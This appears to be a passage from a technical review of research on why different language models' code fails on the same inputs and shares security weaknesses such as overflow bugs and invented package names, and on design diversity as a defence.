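| GPT-4o | Defects4J | 27.8% | 82.6% |
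| GPT-4o | ConDefects | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 7B | Defects4J | 3.3% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 7B | ConDefects | 5.9% | 19.4% |

On the newer bugs, from ConDefects, the two models repeated the original mistake about equally often, in roughly 6% of completions. That may be close to the rate at which a model makes the same mistake without having memorized it. GPT-4o's rate on Defects4J is more than four times as high, which is hard to explain without memorization. Gemma's rate on Defects4J is lower than its rate on the newer bugs, so there is no sign that it memorized the older ones. The comparison is rough, because ConDefects contains contest programs instead of parts of large projects, and GPT-4o came out late enough that its training data could include some of them.

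Defects4J is also unusually easy to memorize. Researchers have used it for years to test programs that find and repair bugs, so its bugs are probably copied and discussed online much more than ordinary bugs are. GPT-4o reproduced the corrected line almost as often as the faulty one (151 times versus 152), as we would expect if its training data contained both.

Guo and colleagues counted each model's repetitions separately, so their figures don't show how often two models repeated the same bug. They also tried a vote that chose the completion most similar to the other models' completions. On average, 51.0% of the winning lines they could classify were correct, about the same as for a single model. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, the vote should have had more of an advantage. However, a faulty line and its correction often differ by only a few characters, so measuring similarity hardly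 separates them.

### Checking what the models had seen

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) addressed the main weakness of the 2025 experiment by checking whether each bug was in the training text, though they did not repeat the experiment with newer models. They used 16,899 Java bugs that can each be fixed by changing a single statement. They tested StarCoder2, Mellum and SmolLM3, which are small but learned most of their code from a public collection, the Stack v2.

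Searching 68 terabytes of code for each bug would be slow, so the researchers used a compact index of 50-character passages, one starting at every fiftieth character of each file. They looked up at least 99 characters at a time, because any stretch of that length in the original file contains a complete indexed passage. They put the statement in the middle of the stretch so that any match would include at least part of it.

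For 67% of the bugs, the training text contained neither the faulty version nor the corrected one. When it contained only one of them, this was more often the correction. The models still wrote the faulty line far more often than the corrected one. This tendency was stronger when the training text included the faulty version, and only slightly weaker when it included only the correction.

These results support the idea that models learn specific faults, but they also show that memorization is only part of the explanation, because exposure to a bug strengthened an existing tendency to make that mistake. Each bug was in the collection because a person had made the same mistake at that point in the code. The surrounding code may therefore make the mistake more likely for anyone, as we would expect if some parts of a program are hard for every author.

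The researchers did not randomize the models' exposure to bugs. A mistake that comes naturally to programmers will appear in more projects, and a model may also be more likely to make it for reasons other than exposure. Those reasons could account for some of the apparent effect of exposure.

The result also depends on how we measure a model's preference. Al-Kaswan and colleagues calculated the probability each model gave to every word or symbol in the two lines. When they compared the lines by their least probable word or symbol, the models favored the corrected line, regardless of what was in their training data. A model can therefore rate the correction higher on one measure and still write the bug.

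Old bugs stay in training text partly because people copy code before its author fixes it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite research showing that 17% of the files in the Stack v2 are copies that have a newer version, and that around 17% of those newer versions are bug fixes. By this estimate, about 3% of the files contain bugs that a newer version fixes.

### Which errors are common to all models

Nogueira and colleagues compared the types of error that seven models made in 86,726 programs that crashed or did not compile. They used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the errors. On a sample of 600, its labels matched those of human experts in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the kind of failure. The table shows how common some types were in each model's programs.

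| Model | Missing imports, share of C++ compilation errors | Out of bounds, share of Java crashes | Unlimited recursion, share of Java crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-v2 | 56.0% | 44.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.2% | 40.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.1% | 39.4% | 29.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 1.0% | 41.7% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 55.9% | 45.3% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 51.2% | 47.6% | 7.9% |
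| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.5% | 49.8% | 9.2% |

Out-of-bounds errors, in which a program tries to read a position that a list does not have, were the most common cause of Java crashes for every model. In one example, a program on the second item of a list tried to read the item two places back. People make this kind of mistake too.

Missing imports, in which a program uses a library function without loading the library, depended much more on the model. They made up nearly all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's C++ compilation errors (532 of 571), but only one of GPT-OSS's 102. The compiler rejects these programs, so this difference between models does not help prevent coincident failures in a finished system. An out-of-bounds error, by contrast, can go undetected until an input triggers it.

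Some differences between models are smaller than the percentages suggest. Unlimited recursion, in which a function keeps calling itself until memory runs out, caused 103 of GPT-4.1-mini's Java crashes and 85 of Qwen2.5's. Those were 30% and 9% of each model's Java crashes, respectively, because Qwen2.5 made many more mistakes of other kinds.

The programming language also affects which errors show up. Numeric overflow, where a result is too large for the space reserved for it, caused 44% of the crashes in Rust but about 5% in the other languages. In its testing mode, Rust stops the program when a number overflows, while C, C++ and Java usually continue with a wrong number. A Rust version and a C version with the same fault would both fail on the same input, but the study would count only the Rust failure because it excluded programs that finished with a wrong answer.

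Two models can have the same mix of error types without sharing any faults. For example, out-of-bounds reads could make up 40% of each model's errors but never occur in both models' code for the same problem. Nogueira and colleagues found which mistakes are widespread, but they did not compare errors problem by problem, so their results can't show which ones coincide.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) has the same limit. Its revised edition covers 126 studies published up to June 2026. Functional bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing, appear in 106 of the studies, and syntax errors appear in 61. Because these are counts of studies that mention a type of bug, rather than counts of bugs, they partly reflect what researchers chose to examine. OpenAI's GPT models appear in 108 of the studies, while Claude and Gemini each appear in fewer than 13.

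Gao and colleagues conclude that different models, and even different sizes of the same model, tend to produce distinct types of bug on the same task. They also report that generated bugs often overlap with common human errors, and attribute this to the human-written code in the training text. That is plausible, but the overlap alone does not prove it, because people and models would also make the same mistakes if the tasks were hard for both. Gao and colleagues also describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers in which the hard-to-diagnose bugs included misunderstandings, unchecked assumptions and forgotten edge cases, which resemble the mistakes developers make. Invented functions and libraries are more specific to models.

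### Do related models share more?

There is little evidence on whether models inherit faults from the models they are built on. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B is a version of Qwen2.5 14B with further training on code. It made far fewer C++ compilation errors (970 against 2,486), but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that the extra training mainly reduced the number of errors, not the kinds. This fits the idea that models inherit weaknesses, but DeepSeek-Coder-v2, from a different company, has a similar mix of errors.

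Models from the same company can also make different mistakes. GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini both come from OpenAI, yet missing imports account for 1% of one model's C++ compilation errors and 57% of the other's. Choosing models from different companies is therefore a rough substitute for knowing how the models were made, which companies rarely publish in full.

Outside programming, Tieman and Markou found that models with similar writing agree more on wrong answers. This also fits common descent, but similar training text could make models write alike too.

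### What a clearer specification can fix

Bishop's review of the early experiments shows why the specification is an important source of common faults. At Karlsruhe, the process up to and including acceptance testing removed 84 of the 92 faults that did not come from the specification, but only two of the 12 that did. All the teams worked from the same specification. Testers who use it to decide the right answer will repeat its mistakes, and comparing the versions will not reveal those mistakes if all the versions agree.

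A specification can cause coincident failures in three ways. If it is ambiguous, versions that follow one reading will disagree with those that follow the other. If it leaves out a case, many versions may handle that case in the same way, without guidance from the specification. If it is wrong, every version that follows it will produce the same wrong result, and a vote among them won't detect the error.

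Better wording can correct all of these, but it cannot help when an author understands the requirement and uses the wrong method. If the Launch Interceptor specification had stated which angle to use, it would probably have prevented a few of the coding agents' coincident failures, but not the 419 caused by the enclosing-circle mistake. In the 3n+1 puzzle, by contrast, one sentence warning that the first number may be the larger would probably have prevented most of the failures that people and open-weight models shared.

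It is not always clear whether the specification or the programmer is at fault for a mistake. In the mailing-list discussion that Jones started, one participant argued that the students' common mistakes came from an incomplete specification, because they involved boundary cases that nobody had specified. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification. The definition of an angle covers three points on a line, even when the angle is zero, so a careful reader could have worked out that case. A specification that spelled out every such consequence would eventually become as long and as error-prone as a program.

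More detail in a specification can also make versions more alike, as Knight and Leveson argued about UCLA's. If a specification prescribes a formula with a mistake in it, every version will contain that mistake.

Jones replied that mistakes come from both the specification and the code, and expects turning the specification into code to become a much smaller problem as models improve. If so, a growing share of the remaining coincident failures will come from specifications, where using a different model is least likely to help.

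### Experiments that would separate the causes

Testing models on a specification written after their training ended would show how much they depend on remembered solutions. If coincident failures were much rarer on it than on an older problem of similar difficulty, memory would be the likely reason. Guo and colleagues ran a partial version of this experiment on newer bugs, but they asked for single lines instead of whole programs. A new problem may still require old knowledge. For example, a specification about delivery drones could call for the smallest circle around three points, and a model that had learned to use the wrong circle would make the same mistake again.

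To test the effect of wording, researchers could give the same models two versions of a specification that differ in one passage. The circle mistake appeared in 38% of the agents' tested programs. If a clearer sentence lowered this to 10%, we would expect the mistake in about 19 of 50 programs written from the old wording and five of 50 written from the new one, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The new sentence would have to clarify the requirement without giving away the method. "Do not use the circle through all three points" would probably reduce the mistake, but it would show only that models can follow a hint. The closest test with people is Lyu's experiment at Iowa, where no specification faults remained after acceptance testing, but it changed the program and the testing as well as how the specification was handled.

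Training two models on separate collections of code would test the effect of common training text more directly. Researchers would have to keep all copies of a project in the same collection, or the same bug could end up in both. If the two models still failed together as often as two models trained on the same collection, the inputs would be the more likely cause. But a widespread mistake might be in both collections, so it would be better to plant particular bugs in one of them at random. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared bugs that happened to be present in or absent from the training data, and all their models were trained on the Stack v2. Few good models are open enough for such work. Of the top 50 models on one coding leaderboard in October 2025, only two had public training data, and both were versions of StarCoder2.

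A similar experiment could test whether distillation passes on faults. Researchers would distil one model from a parent known to produce a particular fault and another from one that doesn't, then check whether only the first distilled model produces it.

Comparing models with human programmers would help separate causes that affect everyone from those that affect only models. The programmers would have to work from the same new specification as the models, without AI assistance, and their code would have to be run on the same tests. If their code failed on the same inputs as the models' code, the likely cause would be the problem or its wording. If only the models' code failed on those inputs, learned faults or common descent would be more likely. Almeida and colleagues' comparison comes closest to this design, but its three puzzles, and many solutions to them, had been online for years.

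Even this experiment would leave some doubt, because people also learn from a common stock of textbooks and examples. In a reply to Jones, Martyn Thomas recalled Knight and Leveson's explanation that people taught in much the same way make the same oversights, and suggested that language models may have a similar weakness. To test that, the human group would need programmers with different training. Recruiting from different universities would not be enough, since Knight and Leveson's students came from two universities and shared faults across both.

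## Security weaknesses that several models share

Different language models tend to write code with the same kinds of security weakness. It is less clear whether these weaknesses appear on the same tasks, or whether an attack on one model's program would also work on another's. Most studies count types of weakness, and shared types are the easiest overlap to find and the least informative.

### Three kinds of overlap

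Two models have class overlap if the same CWE class appears in the output of both, even in programs for different tasks. They have task overlap if their programs for the same task contain the same weakness. They have exploit overlap if one malicious input works against both programs.

If two models each write a website where customers download invoices, and neither program checks that an invoice belongs to the customer requesting it, there is task overlap. If both programs also number the invoices 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is exploit overlap too, because anyone can read other people's invoices on either site by changing the number in the address. If one program instead gives each invoice a long random name, the same attack fails there, although the check is still missing. If the second model had left out the check only in some other program, such as a message board, there would be only class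 overlap.

Large samples of code from different models almost inevitably share some classes of weakness. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports 45 kinds of weakness in Python code written by people, 45 in ChatGPT's, 45 in Qwen's, and 43 in a third model's. Two models can match this closely without ever making the same mistake on the same task.

### Three assistants, three office tasks

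In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) compared ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini in July 2026. They asked each assistant for three Python scripts that an office worker might want: one to collect product prices from a website, one to send emails from a template, and one to sort incoming files into folders. The prompts were identical, and each assistant wrote each script once. Claude Code then reviewed the nine scripts, with instructions to list at most five problems in each. It listed five every time, then merged the 45 findings into 17 classes.

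Nine of the 17 classes of security weakness appeared in code from all three assistants, and only three were unique to one assistant. Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk depends on the type of task, not on the model.

The count of shared classes is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because chance alone would produce a similar overlap. ChatGPT's scripts had 13 of the classes, Copilot's 14 and Gemini's 12. (These add up to 39, but the reported overlaps imply 40, so the figures contain a small error.) If each assistant had drawn its classes at random from the list of 17, a given class would appear in all three with probability 13/17 × 14/17 × 12/17, or 0.44. On average, 7.6 classes would then appear in all three, compared with the nine observed, and about 14.7 would appear in at least two, compared with the 14 observed.

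This calculation covers only the 17 listed problems, each of which appeared in at least one script. The full CWE list has hundreds of entries, and three assistants would be very unlikely to have the same dozen by chance. But most of those entries could not occur in a script that sorts files.

The results for individual tasks are more persuasive. All three price collectors would fetch any address a user supplied, including addresses inside a company's own network. All three email scripts let text in the recipient list alter the message template, and all three file sorters let a configuration file send files outside the intended folder. These results show task overlap, but Kahn and Hastings did not measure exploit overlap because they did not attack the scripts.

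Using Claude Code as the only reviewer may have made the assistants look more alike. If it tends to comment on file paths whenever a script moves files, it will report the same weakness for every assistant. The limit of five may also have hidden differences further down the list. Nobody checked the findings by hand, and some of them, such as unused code, are hardly vulnerabilities.

### Missing overflow checks

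In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) ran a much larger comparison in April. They gave seven models the same 500 prompts, 100 in each of five security-sensitive categories, and collected 3,500 programs. They analysed the programs with COBALT, a tool from the company they founded. COBALT looks for suspicious patterns and translates some of them into formulas. Z3, a general-purpose solver, then searches for values that make each formula true.

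COBALT reported a vulnerability in 55.8% of the programs. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The solver found a value that triggered a vulnerability in 1,055 programs.

| Category | Programs with a reported vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Handling of user input | 56% |
| Passwords and login | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

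Code from all seven models contained the same mistake. A C program usually reserves *n* × 4 bytes of memory to store *n* whole numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap around to zero at 2³², or 4,294,967,296, so when *n* is large enough, the calculated size can be too small.

1. Suppose *n* is 2³⁰ + 1, or 1,073,741,825. The program needs 4,294,967,300 bytes.
2. The multiplication wraps around and gives 4, so the program reserves four bytes.
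3. The program then writes its numbers into that space and overwrites whatever is next to it in memory.

A check on the size of *n* before the multiplication prevents this. None of the seven models included one consistently.

This is the closest the study comes to showing that one exploit works against several models' code, because the same *n* causes the same wrong result wherever the same multiplication appears. Blain and Noiseux also tested seven selected findings by running the code with the solver's values. These runs triggered a memory overflow in one program by Llama and one by GPT-4o, both apparently written for the same prompt.

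Blain and Noiseux describe the solver's findings as "formally proven exploitable", which is too strong. The solver shows only that some number makes the multiplication wrap around in 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers use 64-bit memory sizes, where 4,294,967,300 does not wrap. An attacker must also be able to choose *n* without another part of the program rejecting it. Of the seven selected findings, four caused memory faults, one led to a cracked password, one led to a successful database attack, and Python itself blocked the seventh. Because these cases were hand-picked, they do not show how often COBALT raises false alarms.

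Telling the models to write secure code made little difference. On an earlier set of 50 prompts, five models produced vulnerable code 64.8% of the time with ordinary instructions and 60.8% when asked to follow good security practice, including protection against overflow, a drop of ten vulnerable programs out of 250. Mistral Large improved from 66% to 54%, while Llama 3.3 went from 68% to 70%, a difference of one program. The vulnerability rate for memory allocation barely changed in any model, so giving every model the same security instruction is unlikely to remove this shared weakness.

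Other kinds of help have worked better. Kahn and Hastings cite an experiment in which a short security prompt reduced vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's code by up to 56%. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had models write their own security hints before coding. They found that the hints helped most when they named the particular weakness and explained how it could arise in the task.

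Blain and Noiseux also gave 89 vulnerable programs back to the models that had written them for a security review. The models recognized 70 of them (79%). The lowest rate was GPT-4o's, at 12 of 18, and the highest was Mistral Large's, at 17 of 17. Every program in the test was supposed to be vulnerable, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. With that limitation, the results suggest that the models can recognize weaknesses in a review that they do not avoid when writing code.

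Some models seem to call every program vulnerable. In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested 20 older models on 531 programs, of which 477 were apparently vulnerable. Two models detected every vulnerable program and scored 94.64% on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Calling all 531 programs vulnerable would produce exactly that score. Blain and Noiseux would need to include secure programs in their test to rule out this behavior.

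### The commonest weaknesses of each model

Mou and colleagues also measured how often each of the 20 models wrote secure code for 18 classes of weakness, with 18 tasks per class. Almost all the models did worst on the same three classes: passing user input to the operating system as a command, accepting dangerous uploaded files, and integer overflow. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) tested five code models on 1,404 prompts in eight languages. All five did poorly at avoiding weak random-number generators, with 47% to 55% of programs judged secure.

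Within each study, then, the models have similar weak spots. Between the two studies, the weak spots change.

| Weakness | Judged secure, Mou and colleagues | Judged secure, Datta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 6% to 33% | 68% to 84% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 89% to 100% | 62% to 74% |
| Passwords written into the code (CWE-798) | 50% to 89% | 83% to 93% |

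Command injection had the worst results of any class in one study and better-than-average results in the other. The studies did not test the same set of models, but both included members of the CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder families, so different models are unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The prompts and the method of judging the code probably matter more. A list of a model's most common weaknesses therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the model, and lists for several models are similar partly because the models were tested on the same benchmark.

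In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) gave ten older models 84 prompts for C and C++ programs. CodeQL, which scans code for known patterns of weakness, reported unchecked return values in code from every model, from six findings for Llama 2 to 44 for GPT-3.5. A program with this weakness does not check whether an operation has failed. CodeQL also reported unsafe copying into a fixed block of memory in code from all ten models. Many other classes of weakness appeared in code from only one or two models.

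Weaknesses appear less often in code from real projects than in benchmarks, whose prompts usually invite a particular weakness. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined files on GitHub that were labelled as written by AI tools and found no identifiable weakness in 87.9% of them. The rate of weaknesses varied more by programming language than by tool. It was 16% to 19% for Python, about 9% for JavaScript and 3% to 7% for TypeScript.

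Several researchers attribute the similarities to training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models differed only slightly and made broadly the same errors. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) calls training data the most plausible source of such consistency. Models repeat old bugs from their training text, but they would also produce similar results if the tasks were hard to do securely.

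### Different profiles in web applications

A February 2026 study by Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues found clear differences between models. The researchers had six models, including Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, write 1,050 programs, most of them complete web applications such as shops and blogs. They scanned the code for weaknesses with CodeQL and Semgrep. For each model, they profiled which weaknesses tended to accompany each visible feature, such as logging in or uploading a file, and then compared the profile with new applications by the same model.

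With Semgrep's findings, the profile correctly listed at least one weakness in 72.5% of the new applications, compared with 20.3% for a random list of the same length. When the researchers used another model's profile, the average share of an application's weaknesses that the profile listed fell by 16.4 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.36, which implies a drop from about 62% to 46%.

Kordonsky and colleagues emphasize the drop, which was several times larger than the variation between repeated runs and shows that the models have distinct habits. But the wrong profile still listed about three-quarters as many of the weaknesses as the right one, so the models also share many of them.

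Both findings can be true because a profile records how often a weakness occurs with each feature, whereas class overlap records only that it occurs somewhere. Suppose that two models write weaknesses into three features at these rates:

| Feature and weakness | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Login: predictable random numbers | 60% | 20% |
| Upload: unsafe file names | 20% | 60% |
| Search: SQL injection | 50% | 50% |

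Suppose two models produce the same three classes of weakness at different rates. An application by model A has a 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 chance of containing each class, and one by model B has a 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 chance. The models overlap completely in which classes they produce, but their profiles are still easy to tell apart. If each application is written independently, two by model A share an average of 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.65 classes, while one by A and one by B share 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.25 = 0.49. Using a different model for the second application therefore reduces the expected overlap by only about a quarter.

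These habits vary with the wording of a request. When the researchers reworded requests without changing their meaning, their measure of how far the same weaknesses persisted ranged from 12% for Grok to 36% for Composer. The comparison also covers the same feature in different applications. This comes closer to showing overlap on the same task than a list of weakness classes does, but it does not show that one input would exploit both programs.

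### How many shared tasks chance would produce

As with coincident failures, a researcher has to compare the number of tasks on which both models' programs are vulnerable with the number expected by chance. Suppose two models write programs for the same 100 tasks, and model A's programs are vulnerable on 40 and model B's on 30. If the vulnerabilities were unrelated, B's programs would be expected to be vulnerable on 30% of A's 40 tasks, which is 12. If the researcher finds 25, the overlap is about twice what chance would produce.

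| | B vulnerable | B not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vulnerable | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| A not vulnerable | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The correlation coefficient φ, applied here to tasks instead of test inputs, is

φ = (100 × 25 − 40 × 30) / √(40 × 30 × 60 × 70) = 1,300 / 2,245 ≈ 0.58

The highest possible value here is 0.80, because B has only 30 vulnerable programs to share.

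*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that seven tools answered the same 81 Python prompts and that at least 73% of the programs were vulnerable. If two tools each had a 73% rate and their failures were independent, both would write vulnerable programs for about 43 of the 81 prompts. The rates alone therefore don't show whether two tools fail on the same prompts more often than chance would predict.

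When two models both write vulnerable code at very high rates, they must fail on many of the same tasks. In Mou and colleagues' test of command injection, ChatGPT and Llama 2 13B each wrote vulnerable code on 17 of 18 tasks, so both failed on at least 16 of the same tasks. The number expected by chance is 16.1. At moderate rates, the overlap can vary widely. Datta and colleagues' percentages imply that Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama each failed on 74 of 152 prompts about random numbers. About 36 shared failures would be expected by chance, but the actual number could be anywhere from 0 to 74.

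Even a table for each pair of models can mislead if it mixes easy and hard categories. If two models had Blain and Noiseux's average vulnerability rates in all five categories, and their vulnerabilities were unrelated within each category, both would produce vulnerable code on 35.5% of all tasks, compared with the 31.1% predicted from their overall rate of 55.8%. This would give a φ of about 0.18 solely because the same categories are difficult for both models. Researchers should therefore calculate the expected overlap within each category and add up the results.

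Some of the necessary data should already exist. Blain and Noiseux say they published all 3,500 programs with the solver's labels. Datta and colleagues say they released their generation logs and security scores, and Shahid and colleagues say they released their code and scan reports. Several models answered the same prompts in all three studies, so anyone could fill in a table like the one above for every pair of models. Measuring exploit overlap would take more work, because it requires finding an input that exploits one program and running it against the other models' programs for the same task.

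### Errors that scanners repeat

A scanner applies the same rules to every program, so it tends to make the same mistakes on different models' code. Suppose that ten of 100 tasks call for a function that a scanner always reports as dangerous, even when the program uses it safely. On the other 90 tasks, two models each write vulnerable code 20% of the time, independently of each other. On average, the scanner will report 28 vulnerable programs for each model and 13.6 tasks on which both models' programs are vulnerable, compared with 7.8 expected by chance. The false alarms alone produce a correlation (φ) of 0.29. Random false alarms instead make a real correlation look weaker.

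Kordonsky and colleagues checked a sample of their scanners' findings by hand and judged 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's to be genuine. The false positives could make a model's profile look more distinctive if the rules misfire on that model's style, or make all the models look alike if the rules misfire on every login page.

Scanners also miss weaknesses. Mou and colleagues compared CodeQL with human experts on three sets of programs and found that they agreed 56% to 71% of the time. They disagreed mostly because CodeQL overlooked flaws. A weakness that the scanner cannot detect never appears in the overlap, however many models share it. Blain and Noiseux ran CodeQL on 90 programs for which the solver had found a value that triggers a flaw, and CodeQL reported none of the flaws. Either CodeQL missed a widespread weakness or COBALT reported many that would do no harm on a modern computer.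 Either way, the most widely shared weakness in one study would be absent from a study that used the other tool.

The number of classes also depends on the scanner. On the same code, the three scanners that Shahid and colleagues used reported 37, 10 and 3 classes. The 37 are probably not all separate. Four file-path classes have identical counts for every model, as we would expect if one CodeQL rule carries four CWE labels. Two models that each triggered that rule once would then appear to share four classes.

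How a study treats unusable output can also make models appear to agree. Datta and colleagues counted incomplete programs and plain-English answers as insecure, to avoid rewarding a model for writing no code. This is sensible for ranking models, but two models that both give an incomplete answer to a long prompt would appear to share a vulnerability. Shahid and colleagues had the reverse problem, because CodeQL could not analyse programs that did not compile. Llama 2 produced many such programs, which may be why CodeQL reported so few findings for it.

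### Invented package names

Programs often rely on packages, ready-made code that users install from a public collection. Language models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and upload malware under it, a practice known as slopsquatting. If two models invent the same name, one malicious package can reach the users of both. This shared weakness is unusually easy to measure, since a researcher only has to compare the two models' lists of invented names.

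*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that recent models invent package names at rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. The model with the lowest rate mentioned invented packages 1,098 times over 39,969 prompts, using 605 different names, so each name came up 1.8 times on average. These figures show that the model repeats itself, but not whether different models invent the same names, since two models could each invent 605 names and have all or none of them in common.

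Every 2026 model tested in *The Range Shrinks* invented package names more often for Python than for JavaScript, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The earlier study *We Have a Package for You!*, by Spracklen and colleagues, had found the reverse. This shared tendency resembles class overlap, because models can go wrong in the same language without inventing the same names.

Some wrong package names seem more likely than others to recur across models. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) used an automatic classifier to check 823 package recommendations by models that run on a user's own computer. The name it flagged most often was "pil", which is how Python code refers to a package listed as Pillow. Any model trained on ordinary Python code could make that mistake. There is less reason to expect two models to independently invent a name such as "codegenplus".

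The same study shows how labelling errors could distort a comparison between models. The classifier marked 179 recommendations as invented, but half of those names existed in Python's public package collection and had been flagged because their descriptions looked suspicious. Some of these packages may be dangerous, but if two models both recommended one, a count based on the classifier's labels would wrongly include it as a shared invention.

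### Why a vote misses a shared vulnerability

A vulnerable program usually gives correct answers to ordinary users. All nine scripts in Kahn and Hastings's study did what the prompt asked, and all nine had vulnerabilities. If three such programs ran side by side, they would agree until an attacker supplied an unusual input. A program with the overflow mistake can process lists of up to 10,000 numbers a million times without failing, because the multiplication wraps around only when a list has more than a billion numbers. Even extensive testing on ordinary inputs therefore provides almost no evidence of whether the programs share this weakness.

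If two of three versions share a weakness, they can outvote the secure version when a malicious input arrives. Many weaknesses also cause no wrong output, so comparing outputs cannot detect them. A login page that allows unlimited guesses still responds correctly to each guess. A program that stores passwords with weak protection still accepts the right password and rejects wrong ones. Three programs that generate random security codes should all give different codes, so comparing the codes cannot reveal that one program's are predictable.

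Running several versions can even increase the danger. Suppose each of three versions independently has a 30% chance of containing a certain weakness. The chance that at least two contain it, enough to corrupt the vote, is 22%. But if an attacker can do damage through any one version, for example by reading files on a computer that all three use, the risk is the chance that at least one contains the weakness, which is 66%. If either all three versions or none contained it, both figures would be 30%. For this second kind of damage, versions with different weaknesses are worse than identical ones, unless the operator isolates each version from the others and from the data they protect.

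## Making programs differ and using their disagreements

Some researchers have tried to get language models to write more varied programs, hoping they will fail on different inputs. Others accept that failures overlap and treat disagreement between programs as a warning that at least one is wrong.

### Different code, same assumption

Suppose a payroll system has to calculate the length of a night shift from its start and end times. Program A converts both times to minutes, subtracts the start from the end, and adds a day if the result is negative. Program B counts forward minute by minute from the start time until it reaches the end time. One program uses a formula and the other a loop, so they would score as very different on a measure of structural diversity.

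Both programs correctly give eight hours for an ordinary shift from 23:00 to 07:00. They also give eight when the clocks go back in autumn and the shift lasts nine hours, and when the clocks go forward in spring and it lasts seven. Both authors assumed that every day has 24 hours, so the programs fail on exactly the same shifts, and would still do so if one of them were written in another programming language.

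Jones mentions a project that wrote five versions of a 23,000-line specification in five languages, and comments that the question of correctness has moved from the code to the specification.

Structural diversity is more useful against faults that depend on how the code is written. Two programs that use faster methods may outvote one that runs out of time because its method is slow. Compiler bugs are another example.

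### Galápagos: rewriting a program and proving it equivalent

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and a bug in it can silently turn correct source code into a faulty program. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) describes a tool that protects against this with program variants written by a language model. Three of the five researchers later ran the Launch Interceptor experiment with coding agents.

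The tool works on one function at a time, which serves as the reference:

1. GPT-4o receives the function's C code and a request for several substitutes that are "different but equivalent", in either C or Go.
2. The tool discards any variant that does not compile, alone or inside the larger project, and any that fails the project's tests.
3. A checker called alive-tv compares each remaining variant with the reference and tries to prove that both give the same output for every possible input. The tool discards the variant if the checker finds a difference or cannot complete the proof.
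4. The tool combines the reference and the surviving variants in one program, which runs them all and compares their results. If they all agree, it returns the result. If any of them differs, it stops.

Ron and colleagues tried this on 30 short functions from six open-source libraries for cryptography, audio and video. Of 600 variants, 455 passed the tests, but the checker proved only 170 equivalent (this figure is from the results table; the introduction gives 234). Some of the others may have been correct, because the checker could not handle certain instructions.

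At least one variant really was wrong. The original function adds two numbers and twice their product. For 131,074 and 51,111,936, the reference returns 13,398,943,041,538 and the variant returns 7,235,012,610, an error the project's tests had missed. The variant's result is exactly what the formula gives if the product wraps around in 32-bit arithmetic, so this is probably the same kind of overflow mistake that Blain and Noiseux found in code from every model they tested.

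The researchers tested the protection against three known bugs in the Clang compiler, one of which made a program print −1 instead of −3. In all three cases, Clang mistranslated the reference but none of the variants, so the results differed and the program stopped instead of returning a wrong answer. Compiler bugs often depend on the exact form of the code, so a rewritten function can avoid them. However, three bugs are a small sample, and another bug might affect every variant.

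Some of the diversity also disappears during compilation. The 170 equivalent variants produced only 93 different pieces of machine code at the compiler's highest optimization setting. For one audio function, all ten Go variants compiled to the same machine code, so running more than one of them gives no protection against a compiler bug.

Galápagos cannot remove a mistake in the reference, because the equivalence proof that makes the variants trustworthy also ensures that they share every fault in the reference's logic. If the reference is payroll program A, the checker accepts only variants that give eight hours on the night the clocks go back. If GPT-4o happened to correct the mistake in one variant, the checker would reject that variant as not equivalent.

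The method is also limited to functions that only calculate a result, because running a function several times must not, for example, send several emails. Running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of versions.

### Asking for different algorithms

A model that writes programs from the specification instead of a reference program can choose a different algorithm each time, but it often doesn't. In *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025) had a small language model sort correct solutions to contest problems by algorithm. On easy problems from the AtCoder website, 25 solutions by people used about three different algorithms on average, while 25 by a model used about two. GPT-4o was among the most accurate models and the least varied.

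Combining three models' solutions hardly increased the variety on those problems. On easy problems from another site, Codeforces, it raised the effective number of algorithms, a measure that gives little weight to rarely used ones, from 1.72 for the most varied single model to 1.92 for the three combined. The small model's sorting was imperfect, and in one case it classified calculating N × N × N and listing every combination as the same approach.

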